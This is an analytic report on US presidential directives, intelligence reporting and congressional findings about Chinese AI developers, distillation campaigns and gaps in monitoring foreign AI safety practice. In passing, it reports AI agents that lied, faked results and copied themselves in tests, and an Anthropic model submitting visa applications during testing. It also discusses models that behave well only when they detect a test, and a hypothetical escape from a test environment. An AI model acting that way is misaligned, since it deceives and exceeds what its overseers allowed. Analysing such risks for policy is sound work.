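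The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes recovering from "technical malfunctions" as well as from attacks. The term appears nowhere else in the public text. The drafters may have cut the passage that used it, or the passage may be in the annex.

### Sharing findings with allies

The secretary of state must consult the director of national intelligence and write a strategy for working with allies and partners on foreign AI threats. The strategy should cover sharing the director's findings "as appropriate", so officials can withhold anything that might expose a source.

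Sharing matters because the United States can't contain some of these dangers alone. If the DNI learned that a Chinese open-weight model gave real help to people making pathogens, keeping it off American computers would not stop people in other countries from using it. Allies might send information back, since British and Japanese government institutes also test Chinese models.

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3. Their assessment shows how useful such cooperation can be when the results are public, although neither the State Department nor the DNI is known to have taken part. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman that Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model. But he contrasted Moonshot's claim that it was comparable to the best American models with the joint assessment.

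The strategy covers only friendly governments. Biden had asked the State Department for guidance on engaging competitors about AI norms, but NSPM-11 contains no similar request. If the DNI learned that a Chinese laboratory was about to lose control of a model, the strategy would help American diplomats warn London and Tokyo but not Beijing, which would be best placed to stop the accident.

### Partnerships with American developers

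Section 4(c) is a counterintelligence measure. The defence and energy secretaries, the DNI and the director of the NSA had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help protect the most advanced American AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the aim as guarding frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The agencies could share intelligence on threats, help vet employees, join companies in mock attacks on AI systems, and better protect data centres. They could also support security research that companies can't do alone.

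Trump singled out "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on an American model's answers. Agencies working on these attacks could learn about foreign developers as well as protect American ones. A company that detects distillation can see what the rival is requesting. If thousands of accounts linked to a Chinese laboratory ask only for worked examples of long programming tasks, the laboratory is probably weak at such tasks. The memorandum does not require companies to share this information, but a company that receives intelligence has a good reason to share some in return.

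The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes such cooperation more awkward. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies, including his demand that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year on grounds that include "threat intelligence sharing". An agency could therefore keep exchanging warnings about Chinese spies with a company it otherwise considers an unacceptable supplier.

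### Where this leaves CAISI

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, but not to the commerce secretary. Its public text mentions neither the Commerce Department nor CAISI.

On paper, section 4(e) ends the arrangement in the AI Action Plan, which had CAISI, the Energy Department and two White House bodies working alongside the intelligence agencies on foreign frontier AI. It assigns the work to the DNI and the intelligence agencies alone. The Energy Department keeps a role only through its own intelligence office. The president's science adviser is one of the memorandum's fifteen addressees but has no role in the collection order.

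CAISI has kept its own work because Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance but not the Action Plan. It assessed three Chinese models in the four months after the memorandum, and it still has its instructions from the commerce secretary. But it has a weaker claim on the DNI's help. Its testers could ask ODNI what filters Z.ai runs around its own service, for example, but NSPM-11 would not give their request priority. Commerce Department officials who enforce export controls are in the same position, although they could clearly use intelligence on where Chinese developers get their chips. The memorandum does not prevent the DNI from helping either group, so the help they get depends largely on how well Commerce and ODNI work together.

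The memorandum could also lead to a second, secret programme for testing foreign models. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the new approach "brings testing in-house", whereas Biden had sent testing through the civilian standards institute that houses CAISI. Nguyen was referring to AI that US agencies want to use, but Trump also asked for an AI test range for national security and for standard testing methods from the NSA and the DNI. Once these exist, the NSA could run a Chinese model through them and keep the results secret. It could also test an unreleased model if a source had supplied the weights, which CAISI could hardly do in an unclassified evaluation.

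CAISI would still have the advantage of publishing its results. American companies considering a Chinese model can read them, and so can the model's developer, who might fix the faults.

### Signs of implementation

Little is public about what agencies have done under the memorandum. By early December 2026 the annex was three months past its deadline, and there was no known confirmation that the White House had finished it. Its stated purpose, to "address sensitive national security issues", is vaguer than the description of Biden's annex, which mentioned countering adversaries' use of AI. If the annex lists questions about Chinese laboratories, the agencies will follow that list, and the exact wording of section 4(e) will matter little.

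No public version of the State Department's strategy is known either. The best evidence on the partnerships with developers is discouraging, but it dates from August 2026, two months after Trump signed the memorandum and two months before the partnerships were due. The Senate Intelligence Committee was still hearing then that the government failed to warn AI companies about foreign spying.

The White House did not publicise the collection order. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, covers faster adoption, computing facilities, recruitment, autonomous weapons and the new partnerships with companies, but not section 4(e). The White House may have considered the order routine or preferred not to advertise spying. The omission makes it harder for outsiders to press for results.

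The order also came at a bad time, because ODNI lost the senior officers who oversaw analysis of China that same month. The planned reserve of outside AI experts might make up for some of this if it included people who had run large training runs and could recognise one from fragments of evidence. But Trump asked for the reserve to support federal work on AI and national security in general, so its members might not work on foreign AI at all.

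### How experts received the memorandum

Early commentators wrote almost entirely about how American agencies would use AI. Nguyen argued that the government depends on technology it did not build and can't easily abandon, and that the memorandum is an attempt to manage this dependence. He thought the approach was sound, but noted that it doesn't settle whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use of a model.

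Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped run its emerging technology policy, said that the policies affecting national security agencies showed "more continuity than change" from Biden's memorandum. He welcomed the emphasis on human responsibility but doubted that people would trust this White House to act on it. His point about trust applies to intelligence too. Congress can at least examine commanders' responsibility for AI in hearings, often in public, but the collection order has no public milestones, so outsiders have to trust the DNI almost completely.

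EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) was much more critical. It objected that Trump had dropped the framework published with NSM-25, which banned some uses of AI and required extra checks on others, without replacing it with anything comparable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, was more favourable. Its statement, Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated rules for military AI and the recruitment of technical staff.

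Nguyen, Horowitz and EPIC did not discuss the order to collect intelligence on foreign AI. Nguyen's silence is the most surprising, because he was once the intelligence community's most senior cyber analyst. When he urged Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law, he listed the weapons rules, the checks on AI systems, the ban on unlawful surveillance, and money for staff, computing and independent testing, but not the collection order.

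### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, the day after the 120-day deadlines in NSPM-11 fell. The name reflects his attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The week before, he had hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord on policing their own work.

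Clayton chairs the task force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Kupor's membership links the task force to NSPM-11, because his office is responsible for the reserve of AI experts.

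Trump said the task force's purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. He wanted it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He did not list allied governments or the Chinese government.

The charter gives the task force 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an account of a Wall Street Journal story. The members formally adopted the charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that this started the 120 days, so the period should end on 12 February 2027.

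At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

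The leaders still warned American AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

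### Whether the task force covers foreign developers

The task force's reported work is almost all domestic. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That approach is of little use against a laboratory in Beijing, which has not signed the accord and has no reason to share incident reports with Michael.

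The commissioned report on risk could go further and cover foreign models. "Model control" is close to loss of control, and the reported wording doesn't limit it to American models. It would also be hard to write about cybersecurity in late 2026 without discussing Chinese open-weight models. But the council can't order intelligence collection, so it will have to rely on published material to learn about Chinese laboratories' safety practices unless Clayton gives it more. The report could also cover the three areas while discussing Chinese models only as hacking tools.

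Nguyen suggested a broader agenda for the task force. His priorities, according to Daws, included the security of open-weight models and a dialogue between the United States and China. To prepare for it, American officials would want to know which accidents Chinese developers worry about and what those developers already do to prevent them. But Nguyen was advising from outside, and the reports of the first meeting do not mention talks with China.

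Clayton may be the most useful link between the task force and foreign intelligence. If American companies report incidents promptly, he will learn the early signs of trouble with a model, such as unexplained network traffic or a training run that stops without warning. As DNI, he could then ask the NSA and the CIA to watch for the same signs at Chinese laboratories, and section 4(e) would give him a basis for doing so. There is no public evidence that he has made such a request.

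## What the agencies have said in public about Chinese AI

US intelligence agencies have written publicly about China's plan to lead the world in AI, its army's probable uses of language models, and its companies' copying of American models. They have said almost nothing publicly about how Chinese developers handle catastrophic risk. A November 2026 House report comes closer to addressing safety, but it was written by two congressional committees and focused mainly on American companies that use Chinese models.

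An agency's publication on a subject is good evidence that the agency is watching it. If the NSA lists the American models that a Chinese company copied, someone in the government has been studying that company closely. A lack of publications is much weaker evidence that nobody is watching, because agencies publish when a warning will help people protect themselves, when they want a rival to know they have noticed something, or when a statute requires it. Suppose the CIA had a source in a Beijing laboratory who reported that engineers there were skipping tests for loss of control. Few Americans could act on the report, and publishing it might expose the source, so the CIA would probably keep it secret.

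### Two Annual Threat Assessments

The Annual Threat Assessment is the intelligence community's yearly public report on threats to the United States. The 2025 edition covers Chinese AI mostly in one paragraph on technology, with a few related judgements elsewhere in the chapter on China (ODNI, 2025).

| ODNI's judgement in 2025 | Confidence word | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| China has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 | "almost certainly" | Aims for its capabilities |
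| The Chinese army plans to use language models for deception, fake news, imitating people and attack networks | "probably" | Hostile use |
| Beijing will feel emboldened to run influence operations more often as it fields AI | "likely" | Hostile use |
| Chinese companies lead the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance | None | Capabilities |
| China will struggle to make advanced chips well and in volume without the best chipmaking machines | None | Inputs |
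| China has announced initiatives to win support for its vision of AI governance | None | Diplomacy, with some bearing on posture |

The intelligence community's writing standards define "almost certainly" as a probability of roughly 95 to 99 per cent, and "probably" and "likely" as roughly 55 to 80 per cent. ODNI was therefore much surer of China's ambition than of its army's plans. This is unsurprising, because Beijing made its 2030 AI goal public in 2017, while armies keep their plans for deception secret.

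ODNI came closest to describing China's stance on catastrophic AI risk in its sentence on AI governance, which an analyst could have written from press releases. In the chapter on China, ODNI did not discuss whether Chinese officials worry about losing control of a model or whether Chinese developers test for that risk.

ODNI was willing to discuss Chinese accidents in another field. In a passage on biosecurity, it criticised the censorship that stopped doctors in Wuhan from warning the world about Covid-19. It also reported the CIA's view that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and considered how someone might have caught the virus in a laboratory or while collecting samples. These questions about posture cover how safely people worked, who knew about a problem and whether the government let them report it. An analyst could ask nearly the same things about an AI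 laboratory. ODNI may have treated the two fields differently because Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, whereas no AI accident in China is known to have hurt anyone in the United States.

ODNI's next assessment, published on 18 March 2026, gave AI more prominence. ODNI had covered Chinese AI under China in 2025, but in 2026 it gave technology its own section for the first time, according to Kozlowskyj (2026) in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. The assessment again mentioned China's goal of displacing American leadership by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) adds that ODNI called AI a "defining technology" and China the most capable competitor. ODNI discussed the use of AI in combat and economic competition, but not in disinformation.

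That last change shows how little an omission from the report proves. A year earlier, ODNI's one explicit forecast of how the Chinese army would use language models had included fake news. The army is unlikely to have dropped the idea in that time, and more probably American officials changed their minds about what belonged in the report.

According to Kozlowskyj, the 2026 assessment treats AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. Officials with that focus would have had little reason to say much about laboratory carelessness, though a short summary of the assessment could easily leave out a sentence about accidents.

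### The September 2026 warning on distillation

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. For example, the developer might send the teacher a million programming problems, discard any answer whose code fails to run, and train the student to make each remaining answer more probable given its problem. The student gains much of the teacher's skill, although the developer never gets the teacher's weights. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because the student can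 learn the method as well as the result.

Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026) told senators in April that big AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its fast, cheap Gemini Flash series, and that academics use distillation in research. According to Just Security, the campaigns disclosed in early 2026 were adversarial because they used fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded the American companies' defences.

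American companies had complained first. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Fox News). OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to Mahmood. In April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were running such campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The three agencies went further by naming all six companies and the models they had allegedly copied.

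| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Copied coding and customer-service skills from Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Copied reasoning and coding from Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
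| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Copied Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding of Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-5.5, and also copied from Claude |

The agencies also described how the companies got access. American developers don't sell their services in China, so the companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers that strip out information about the user, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of programmers shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk. If an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

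### How good the evidence is

In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*) objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. That is too strong, because the agencies' lists of models and dates are specific enough for the companies to contest. But the lists are still assertions that outsiders can't check against the records the agencies relied on.

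Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied all twelve models by mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and given the wrong end date. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot didn't need a proxy to use it. These slips suggest hasty drafting, but they don't undermine the main accusation.

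The agencies' broadest and least well supported claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, more than a supplement to other work. The agencies say the companies extracted "billions" of tokens, while DeepSeek's technical report puts the main training data for V3 at 14.8 trillion. Even ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. The comparison understates the value of these answers, because developers use such material late in training, when a fairly small amount can greatly improve a model's reasoning. Distillation could well be essential to these companies, but the published figures don't show that it is.

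The claims about Moonshot are the most interesting for judging what the agencies watch. An American company can see from its logs that suspicious accounts sent it millions of requests, but it can't easily tell whether the answers went into Kimi K3 or into some abandoned experiment. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese companies had built systems to spot American countermeasures. They may have inferred all this from the released models, since a model trained on another model's answers sometimes reveals it, for instance by calling itself Claude. But they may have had a source inside a Chinese company or intercepted its communications. If so, the same access might reveal how Moonshot tests its models for danger, because someone who knows what went into Kimi K3 probably knows who tested it.

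The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They judged that it was "likely" aware of the copying, which is weaker than saying that it ordered or directed the campaigns.

### The Chinese reply

China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, which Chen and Li reported. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. None of the six companies is known to have replied in detail.

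The ministry's defence of distillation partly misses the point, because the American agencies had also called the technique legitimate. They objected to distilling restricted models, disguising accounts and breaking terms of use, and the ministry's reported remarks don't address those practices. The accusation against American companies raises a fair question, but anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, and its licence may permit distillation.

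Safety came up on both sides, though neither government made much of it. In the summary of their advisory, the American agencies described the harm as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". Just Security argued for government action to keep copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. In February, Anthropic had argued that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the models they copy. If a developer collects only worked solutions to hacking exercises, its student model learns to hack without seeing any examples of refusing. How the developer then adds its own safeguards is a question about posture. Kratsios also worried about lost protections, but the ones he mentioned included mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

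Unnamed experts in the Global Times article warned that restricting international exchanges on models and safety testing would damage AI safety evaluation. Their point is reasonable, though the outlet has an obvious interest in making it.

The American agencies recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make copying less useful. This advice could backfire if a Chinese developer unknowingly trained on slightly faulty code, because the faults could end up in an open-weight model that American businesses then download.

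### Complaints that the agencies are behind

*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Their criticism concerns counterintelligence, which public directives have requested more consistently since 2024 than any other work on foreign AI.

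Former officials no longer see the secret files, so they may have been describing how things stood when they left. The September advisory shows that the NSA and the FBI had by then assembled a detailed account of one kind of copying. But that doesn't show they could stop it, and by their own account the copying continued until at least mid-2026. The former officials' criticism also fits what the Senate Intelligence Committee was hearing that summer about poor warnings to AI developers. The partnerships in section 4(c) of NSPM-11 are supposed to improve those warnings.

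The agencies were struggling with such a prominent task that it would be a little surprising if they had done much better at collecting intelligence on foreign safety practice, which no public order clearly assigns to them. They may have, though, because the officers who catch spies in California are mostly not the ones who recruit sources in Beijing.

A month earlier, the House select committee had held its own hearing on economic espionage. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment. John Yang, head of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" and warned against treating people of Chinese descent as suspects. His warning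 is relevant to intelligence work as well as civil rights, because researchers who have worked in both countries are among the people best able to explain how a Chinese laboratory operates.

### The November 2026 House report

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. According to the select committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they had opened the investigation in April, asking where the models came from, how their developers trained them and whether distillation was involved.

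The committees used three companies as case studies: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the Cursor programming tool. The companies had been using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees asked for documents and briefings and reviewed the companies' internal evaluations of the models. Staff also received the classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, security executives and academics. This was a sensible way to learn why American companies choose Chinese models, but a poor way to learn how Chinese developers make them. The chairmen mention no Chinese developer among those they consulted.

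The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner reached five findings:

1. American companies across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms are helping to supply the training data.
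4. Chinese developers give models away as part of a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent, and they have begun to charge for some uses.
5. The risks are increasing as the models become more capable, while their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

The chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications companies. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some networks, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. Models could be harder to remove because a company can adapt one, rename it, and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

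### Whom the fifth finding is meant to protect

The second half of the finding, on behaviour that evaluations may miss, is mostly about danger to the people and companies that rely on a model. In the foreword, the chairmen explain that a company that adopts a model also takes on the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of its developers, who increasingly answer to Beijing. An airline's chatbot might give slanted answers about Taiwan, for example, or a coding model might contain the sort of backdoor that worried the White House, and such faults could do serious damage.

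The first half, on growing capability, is closer to catastrophic risk. The chairmen complain that Chinese developers are making powerful hacking abilities freely available. They give a recent example from South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This kind of attack can harm businesses that don't use Chinese models themselves. A much more capable model could allow attacks on hospitals or power grids in many countries at once.

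The committees did not mention loss of control or accidents during training in any of their five findings. But the weakness they identified in ordinary evaluations also applies to loss of control. A model might behave well whenever it detects a test and disobey its operators at other times, without anyone in Beijing having intended it. An evaluator would face much the same problem as with a deliberate backdoor.

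The committees also interpret the release of models mainly as a commercial strategy. That may be right, but it leaves out safety. A developer that publishes a model with strong hacking skills has either judged the danger acceptable or not considered it properly.

### What the committees wanted, and whose judgements these are

The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings: building American alternatives, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. The group on threat information and defences is the longest, at about five of the report's roughly 50 pages. It has the same general aim as the agencies' September advice that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they see, because a copying campaign spread across several companies can look harmless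 to each of them.

The report is a congressional product, even where it draws on intelligence. Intelligence analysts are supposed to state their confidence in a judgement and record disagreements between agencies. Committee chairmen don't have to, and these two wrote to persuade American companies and other members of Congress. On distillation, the agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying, whereas the chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". Secret briefings may have justified the stronger wording, but it can't be taken as the intelligence community's view.

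The public annexes cover state support for Chinese developers and the links between Z.ai and the Chinese army's cyber force. The classified annex might contain anything from the identities of front companies to reports on Chinese safety tests. It more likely concerns military ties, hacking and copying, given the committees' questions.

### What outsiders have learned about Chinese safety testing

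Private researchers have published more on Chinese AI safety practice than any US intelligence agency is known to have. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported that the firm found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had results available at or before launch.

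These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. A count of 857 releases must include many small or slightly altered versions, which matter less than a company's flagship model. The reported figures also include no American comparison, so they don't show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

Outsiders have also found behaviour directly relevant to loss of control. According to a Reuters review described in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026), agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied, faked results and copied themselves in tests.

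Public sources don't show whether the developers knew about such behaviour before release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models, but the companies could have tested them privately.

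## What the directives cover and what they leave out

NSPM-11 is the only one of the main public texts that orders intelligence collection and is still in force. It plainly covers how strong a Chinese developer is, whom the developer supplies and how well it protects its models. None of the texts plainly covers whether the developer tests for catastrophic dangers, or whether anyone there could stop a training run that went wrong. Some of the wording is broad enough to let an agency look into these questions, but none of the texts requires it to.

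### Four texts side by side

Of the provisions Congress has enacted, Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act deals most directly with adversaries' work on advanced AI, so this comparison uses it as the example from Congress.

| | NSM-25 | AI Action Plan | Section 1535 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Presidential order | Recommendation | Statute | Presidential order |
| Lead | National Security Council staff and ODNI | None among the five bodies named | Deputy defence secretary and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | DNI |
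| Object of collection | "foreign intelligence threats" to the US AI industry | "foreign frontier AI projects" with possible security implications | Adversaries' uses of AI, and any "pursuit or development" of AGI (an assessment, not collection) | Foreign AI technologies, uses, and "governance and policies that pose a threat" |
| Product required | Recommendations on priorities by 22 January 2025 | None | Report by 31 January 2027, with a public part | None from the DNI; a State Department strategy for sharing findings |
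| Status in December 2026 | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 | Not withdrawn | In force until 31 December 2027 | In force |

No single text combines an order to collect, a broad subject and a product due to someone outside the executive branch. The Action Plan covers a broad subject but only gives advice. NSPM-11 orders collection on a broad subject but doesn't require any product to be sent outside the executive branch. Section 1535 sets a deadline and requires a public report, but it assigns the work to a committee that cannot collect intelligence.

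That committee may also be weaker than its membership suggests. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up, although the deadline was 1 April. They did not think this was necessarily worrying, because the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. They were more concerned that Congress had given the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members could delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the hard disagreements for later. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary for a staff briefing on the plans for the committee and suggested topics concerning AI competition with China.

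### Seven facts about a developer in Chengdu

A hypothetical company in Chengdu trains some of China's best models, publishes the weights of most of them and keeps a few private. The table lists seven facts that an American official might want to know about it.

"Plain" means that a first-time reader of the text would expect an agency to look for the fact. "Arguable" means that the words can include the fact, but an analyst would have to argue that they do. "Not covered" means that no ordinary reading includes it. The marks for NSM-25 apply to the memorandum before Trump rescinded it, and none of the marks take classified annexes into account. The words beside each mark are the basis for it.

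| Fact | NSM-25 | AI Action Plan | Section 1535 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of its next training cluster | Not covered: "foreign intelligence threats" | Plain: "foreign frontier AI projects" | Arguable: "pursuit or development" of AGI | Plain: "AI technology stack" |
| Its plan to supply a military cyber unit | Arguable: threats to the "AI ecosystem" | Plain: "national security implications" | Plain: "uses" of AI by adversaries | Plain: "AI applications and uses" |
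| Its theft of a US model | Plain: "foreign intelligence threats" | Plain: "malicious cyber actors, insider threats" | Arguable: "technological" trajectories | Plain: "help secure" American AI |
| How well it guards its own model | Not covered: "foreign intelligence threats" | Arguable: "national security implications" | Not covered: "use" by adversaries | Plain: "security and cybersecurity measures" |
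| Whether it tests for help with biological weapons before release | Not covered: "foreign intelligence threats" | Arguable: "national security implications" | Not covered: "use" by adversaries | Arguable: "governance and policies" |
| An incident in which a model broke out of its test environment | Not covered: "foreign intelligence threats" | Arguable: "national security implications" | Arguable: "technological" trajectories | Arguable: "AI models and systems" |
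| Whether anyone has the authority and a plan to halt a dangerous training run | Not covered: "foreign intelligence threats" | Arguable: "national security implications" | Arguable: "pursuit" and "doctrinal" trajectories | Arguable: "policies that pose a threat" |

Some of these marks need defending.

Section 1535 only arguably covers the cluster, because Congress defined neither "adversary" nor AGI. An analyst would have to argue that a private company in Chengdu is part of an adversary's effort and that a bigger cluster is a step towards AGI. Both arguments are easy to make about China, whose government has made AI leadership a national goal, but a committee that preferred to study the Chinese army could choose not to make them.

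Whether NSM-25 covers the military contract is arguable because it depends on the cyber unit's targets. If the unit breaks into American AI laboratories, its supplier is part of a foreign intelligence threat to the AI industry. If it attacks power stations, Biden's public order on priorities in NSM-25 doesn't apply.

Only section 4(c) of NSPM-11, on partnerships with American companies, clearly implies that agencies should collect intelligence on the theft of American models. It directs agencies to help protect those models, and the White House text adds that the partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence", which agencies would first have to gather. The order in section 4(e) is about foreign technology and does not mention theft. The public order to improve intelligence on foreign spying against the AI industry was in NSM-25, which is no longer in force. Its loss has probably made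 little practical difference, since three agencies published a detailed account of Chinese copying three months later.

The mark for guarding a model is based on the definition of the technology stack, which mentions security measures. That wording is clear, even though the drafters may not have had foreign AI in mind. They also used the stack to define "AI security" in a memorandum that is mostly about protecting American systems, so the coverage of Chinese security measures could be a side effect.

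The row on biological weapons is about the company's test, not the model's ability. Both the Action Plan and NSPM-11 plainly cover the ability. Section 1535 doesn't cover the test, because it deals with adversaries' use of AI. A Chinese weapons programme would count as an adversary, but it could use the model whether or not the company had tested it. A release test is meant mainly to stop lone criminals and small groups, and few readers would call them "adversaries" in a law about great-power competition.

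The breakout comes closest to being clearly covered under NSPM-11. The model's behaviour and the failed barriers are both in scope, but the accident itself is not a technology, a use or a policy, and what the company did afterwards is a matter of governance. Under section 1535, the incident matters mainly because a model's ability to get out of a test environment is evidence of how advanced it is.

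Section 1535 gives the Pentagon's committee a reason to examine who has the authority to halt a training run. The committee has to assess where adversaries are heading, and its forecast of a programme's course will be poor if it ignores what might stop the programme. If the Chengdu company would abandon a run after a bad test, its next model could arrive a year later than its chip purchases suggest. The term "doctrinal" would also cover a Chinese army rule on when officers may override a system. But committee members would have to think of this argument themselves, and they can write a respectable forecast from chips and benchmark scores alone.

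### Where the marks change

Of the twelve marks for the first three facts, eight are "plain" and one is "not covered". Of the sixteen marks for the other four, one is "plain" and six are "not covered". This division roughly separates facts about a rival's strength and hostility from facts about its carefulness. The exception is how well the company guards its model, which is also the safety question closest to ordinary security work.

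The size of the danger doesn't explain this division. A large cluster harms nobody by itself, whereas a laboratory that cannot stop a dangerous run might harm people in many countries. The drafters also knew about the topics they left out. In the Action Plan, which AGORA has archived, the White House admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It recommends that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and that agencies prepare for AI failures that could disrupt critical services. Engineers in China understand their models no better, but all of these recommendations concern AI that Americans build or use.

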